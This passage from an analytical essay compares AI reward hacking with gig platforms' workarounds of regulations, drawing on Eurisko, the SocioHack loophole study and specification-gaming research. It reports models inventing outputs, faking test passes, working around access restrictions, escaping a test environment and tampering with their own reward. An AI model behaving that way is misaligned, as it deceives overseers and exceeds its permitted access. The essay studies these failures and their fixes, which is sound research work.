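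*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) is a draft of 15 changes for the next season. One gave every shot at a small ship some chance of hitting, and another abolished repairs. Human players had also worked around the rules, much as the program had. Many had tried to use robot pilots to get round a limit on the number of pilots, so Housman proposed a more specific ban on robots.

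According to Lenat, the final rule changes made most of the unusual features of Eurisko's fleet useless. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes him as saying that the organisers announced the rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. Eurisko won again with a very different fleet, in which most ships were fast and had no armour, nearly the opposite of the year before. The program had kept a general design principle, that the best value for any feature is usually close to the extreme, and applied it to what the new rules allowed. It therefore found the next best option after the rule change, and only some details, such as the damaged ship that sank itself, stayed close to the old tactics.

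The organisers then asked Lenat not to come back and, by his account, said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. This stopped him, which the rule changes had not done. A developer can likewise withdraw a model, but a city that wants a ride-hailing service is less free to exclude the companies that provide it.

Lenat's part in the search makes the case weaker evidence about machines. Each morning he discarded design rules he considered bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40%, though he credited the program with all the innovative designs.

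### SocioHack

Wei Liu, Xinyi Mou and colleagues ran something like the wargame on a much larger scale, with government regulations instead of tournament rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026) presents SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed their loopholes. Another 20 use invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those invented regulations into fictional worlds.

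In each round, the model in training reads the regulation, the patches so far and the scoring rules, and writes a batch of plans in ordinary language. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes. A second language model works out which actions each plan involves, simulates the consequences and scores the plan. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on its rank within the batch, plus another 0.5 if it beats the best score so far. After the round, the system adds a new patch against each successful exploit.

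The setup closely follows Yudkowsky's story. The objective stays fixed while patches accumulate, and the model gets more reward for exploiting whatever the patches missed. It gets no reward for respecting a regulation's purpose, so the experiment cannot show whether a model whose objective included that purpose would behave differently.

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of using the same model for the same number of attempts. The table shows the results for the 32 real regulations. Precision is the share of a method's plans that matched a loophole the authorities had closed.

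| Method | What changes between rounds | Historical loopholes found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of plans | there is only one round | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting | the list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary search | the pool of plans, by mixing and mutation | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | the patches and the model itself | 61.25% | 90.85% |

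The trained model did best on both measures. But the untrained model found 53.75% of the loopholes in a single batch without any patches, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The model's pretraining data probably included some of the news reports and policy documents that had described these loopholes.

The results on invented rules suggest that memory mattered. In the fictional worlds, the trained model found 52.10% of the planted loopholes, while one large batch from the untrained model found 60.60%. In the realistic invented settings, the trained model found 51.95%, about level with evolutionary search. The researchers instead think that each invented regulation has its weaknesses concentrated in one place, so little is left to discover after the first success, whereas more can still be found in real regulations.

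Memory could also explain a result from the setting based on US drug patents. The model's exploits led to patches in roughly the order of the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, followed by patches resembling bills that Congress has not passed. A model that had read about drug patents might well produce that sequence without discovering anything.

In a further test, models trained only on the real regulations did better on the invented ones than models trained directly on the invented ones, by more than 15 percentage points in the best case. This result is harder to explain by memory. Practice at finding gaps in one set of rules seems to have made the models better at finding them in others, which is also how human tax lawyers learn. This is worrying because the skill carries over to rules whose gaps nobody has closed.

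The researchers also trained four other openly available models in the same way, and these found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes. The behaviour is therefore not unique to one model, but without results from the untrained versions, it is unclear how much of it the training produced.

### Larger penalties and a hundred rounds of patches

In each setting, the scoring rules deduct points for bad outcomes such as a suspended account. The researchers multiplied these deductions by factors from zero to 20 and left the gains unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found. The earlier arithmetic on fines would predict this, because a plan that fits the wording of every rule rarely triggers a deduction.

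They also tried changing the training process in three high-stakes settings, where the undefended model found 70% of the loopholes on average. Making the model's plans less varied worked best, reducing the figure to 57%. The other kinds of change left it between 63% and 73%. All of these defences slowed or narrowed the model's search for loopholes without changing what it earned points for.

The closest match to the nearest unblocked strategy problem came when the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the real settings. The model found 219 distinct loopholes in total, and the system added 198 patches. Scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Many later plans kept the old mechanism and adjusted it to fit the wording of the latest patch, most clearly in the drug patent and credit card settings. The researchers blame the patches, which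 often blocked the visible action that had earned points but not the underlying mechanism.

The researchers conclude that the cycle of exploits and patches never ends, but their figures allow a more hopeful reading. In the last round, none of the model's plans passed in four of the five settings, and only 17% did in the fifth. Plans can also fail because they are malformed, so the patches may not account for all of the failures. Still, the exploits were becoming rarer and less valuable, much as the workarounds on couriers' pay did in New York. But the drug-patent setting alone needed 58 patches, more than a legislature would write for one rule.

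When the researchers asked models outright for loopholes in a regulation, the models often refused, but they almost never refused when the same search was framed as a task of earning points. When asked to review the loopholes it had found, one model flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. By contrast, when METR asked OpenAI's o3 about one of its exploits, o3 answered every time that the user would not have wanted it. Some of what happened in SocioHack may therefore be a failure to see the purpose of a rule, not just indifference to it, whereas Grubhub and Glovo understood the purpose of the rules they worked around.

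SocioHack has several limitations. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the consequences of every plan and decided whether the plan matched a known loophole. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled decisions, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on only 83. The simulator has no courts, customers or journalists, and the researchers present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage. They trained only open models, not the leading companies' closed ones. They also did not test defences such as review by human experts, which might have caught the near-copies that the automatic patches missed.

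### Reasoning models and explicit bans

SocioHack trains models to find gaps. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often finished models exploit gaps without further training. They built eight settings in which models could game the task, which they defined as taking an unintended action that scores well.

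In one setting, the model has to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of the answers. A model games the task if it invents a summary instead of reporting the problem. In another, a sales assistant can meet its quarterly quota only by recording invalid sales. In two settings, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, one of which is wrong. The rest cover customer service, an email assistant that can hide a message recommending a rival, and multiple-choice questions in which a bad answer earns a high score.

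Every leading model tested gamed most of the eight settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

The researchers also compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The trained version gamed the settings more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training consists of coding tasks. Part of the rise came from greater ability, since before the training some of the models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers could not tell whether the training had rewarded cheating directly or whether the models cheated more because they had learned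 to reason towards a goal.

They then tried two remedies. One gave the model an acceptable way out, such as skipping a task it could not do. In the article-summary setting, this cut gaming to below 3% for every model but Grok, which fell to 7%. It helped much less in the coding settings. The other remedy explicitly banned the particular exploit. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but again had little effect in coding. The researchers expect such bans to work less well in practice, because a developer will not usually know which exploit to name.

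Giving a model an acceptable way out, such as skipping an impossible task, is the more relevant remedy for the comparison with platforms. It adds a good option, whereas Yudkowsky's patches remove a bad one and leave the agent to find another. Spain's platforms had a comparable option, and Just Eat took it by employing its riders, but this cost money. A model loses very little by skipping an impossible task unless its score depends on it.

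An AI system can also simply break a rule. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that learned during reinforcement learning to fake passing its tests. It did so in 49.8% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 53.6% when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The model openly violated the ban instead of looking for a way around it. This probably differs from the happiness story because the programmers there put each penalty into the AI's objective, while here the ban was only a sentence in the prompt, and nothing in the training had given the model a reason to obey it.

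Models also get around restrictions on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

### Fixes that worked

Published examples of AI misbehaviour have the same bias as news about platforms. *AI Finds A Way*, for instance, collects 26 cases, chosen because they were surprising, from the work of more than 100 researchers. Nobody would submit a case in which a new rule made a model behave as its makers wished, so evidence of successful repairs deserves particular attention.

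The most direct fix is to remove what makes the exploit rewarding. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which models copied an existing solution in 12% of all their attempts at one set of programming tasks, and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. Copies of the solutions had been left in build folders, software archives, caches and other places, so blocking only one of these would have left several close substitutes. The researchers removed all the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering. A model cannot gain by searching for answers that have been removed, just as Uber could no longer use lockouts to lower its pay per trip once New York had fixed the divisors.

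Repeated penalties can work too, if somebody keeps looking for new exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that most defences either depend on knowing the fault in advance or repair it once and then stop monitoring. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead updates its penalties throughout training. The researchers tested this on clinical counselling and creative writing, where a scoring model trained on human preferences tends to reward stock patterns. Without penalties, those patterns spread to most responses. The evolving penalties allowed longer training and made the responses better and less formulaic.

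Retraining the scoring model on the discovered patterns did not prevent reward hacking, although the retrained version was as accurate as the old one on its test set. Correcting each pattern while the language model was still learning seems to have helped, but this method can penalise only what already shows up in the model's writing.

These fixes do not show that a model has learned a rule's purpose, which Armstrong hoped models could learn from patches. The closest result comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers openly permit an exploit during training and then withdraw the permission. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports tests in which the instructions told two small models about a loophole in their maths exercises. During training, both used it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence about the loophole, the exploit almost disappeared. The models had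 apparently learned when cheating was acceptable, though not quite why, rather than a general habit of cheating.

Anthropic found similar results in its own production environments. In a 2025 study summarised in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only*, models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to sabotage work and fake agreement with their developers' aims. Preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting all helped.

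Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more detail about the company's regular training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training had learned to pile on caveats because doing so earned a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model had also begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned none. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model that had not learned these habits, and changed the training environments. Regulators cannot reset a company in this way, so New York could not have returned Uber to its condition before the 2019 restrictions and tried a different formula.

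In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and checked the environments. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. The company had been producing environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Developers can correct a fault quickly, but only once someone has noticed it and believed the warning.

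To estimate what these efforts had achieved, Anthropic trained another model on 80 environments that it knew to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved to the same degree. The companion post *Training a misaligned reward seeker* calls the experiment a plausible proxy for training without the company's precautions. The experiment probably exaggerates the difference the precautions make, because all of its environments were flawed, compared with roughly one in ten in a normal run. A fairer test would train the same model on the full mix twice, once with the repairs and once without.

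Anthropic also reports that training aimed directly at good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking. Whether the improvement lasts is less certain. Anthropic's related paper on ten kinds of alignment failure, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, did not test whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which the old behaviour might return. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seemed much more misaligned in everyday use than Anthropic's own descriptions had suggested.

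Broad fixes therefore work to some extent, and better than you would expect from the happiness story. The strongest results come from changing what earns a reward. There is still little evidence that models learn the purpose behind a rule and keep to it under further training.

### AI systems and platforms on the five tests

The five tests for a platform case apply to AI systems just as well.

| Test | Eurisko | SocioHack | Labour platforms |
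|---|---|---|---|
| Objective unchanged | yes, winning | yes, a fixed scoring rule | yes, profit |
| Response does the blocked option's job | yes, it won again | partly, since later exploits mostly scored less | partly, about a fifth in the invented lockout example |
| Just outside the wording | yes | yes, as judged by a language model | often, though courts rejected some claims |
| Recurs after a patch | once, mostly with different tactics | many times over 100 rounds | one fairly good case, the lockouts |
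| Recurs when new options appear | unclear, as the new rules created the options | not tested separately | no clear case |

SocioHack's main advantage over the platform record is its evidence of recurrence after a patch. The platforms provide one fairly good example in seven years, while a single SocioHack setting produced as many as 65 loopholes. The researchers could also see every attempt, including the failures, so their count did not depend on publicity. But they chose the 32 real regulations because each had known loopholes. The results therefore show how often a model finds a gap when there is one, but neither they nor the platform record show how often rules have gaps.

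Neither record helps much with the question of new options. SocioHack fixes the list of possible actions in advance, so the model never gains a new one while the rules stay the same. The model does get better at searching during training, which is part of what Yudkowsky had in mind, but new patches are added at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. A simple variant would test this by freezing the patches once the exploits had stopped, giving the simulated agent new actions, and checking whether the old behaviour returned.

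Direct experiments on AI systems are better evidence about AI than Uber's behaviour. However, platforms show a wider range of responses to a rule than a simulation does. A model in SocioHack can write another plan, but it cannot sue the regulator, pay for a ballot measure or leave the market. Its 72 settings would not show that a company might spend $200 million to replace the rule. AI agents that act in the world may have more of these options than a model in a sandbox, including ways of influencing the people who set their limits.

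Platforms also face patches written by people who study the problem and have the power to change the incentive. SocioHack's automatic patches mostly responded to the latest exploit. New York's taxi commission did better by fixing the divisors, although this also weakened the pressure on companies to limit recruitment. A simulation shows such side effects only if its designers thought to include them.

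A SocioHack exploit harms nobody, and its score in points cannot be converted into a measure of harm. In New York, by contrast, tip prompts cost couriers hundreds of millions of dollars, and the city measured how much of that money came back after the new laws. Some companies complied because they also had money to lose. The platform record covers years in which staff, technology and governments changed, so it can show whether a correction lasts after the people who wrote it have moved on. AI developers are beginning to build a similar record from their own training runs, but most of it remains inside the companies.

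To compare the two kinds of evidence more directly, researchers could put New York's old pay formula into a simulation like SocioHack, patch it whenever a model found a way round it, and compare the model's successive responses with what Uber and Lyft did. Because the lockouts have been widely reported, the model's training data would need to end before 2019, or researchers would need to use a rule so new that nobody had yet written about its loopholes.
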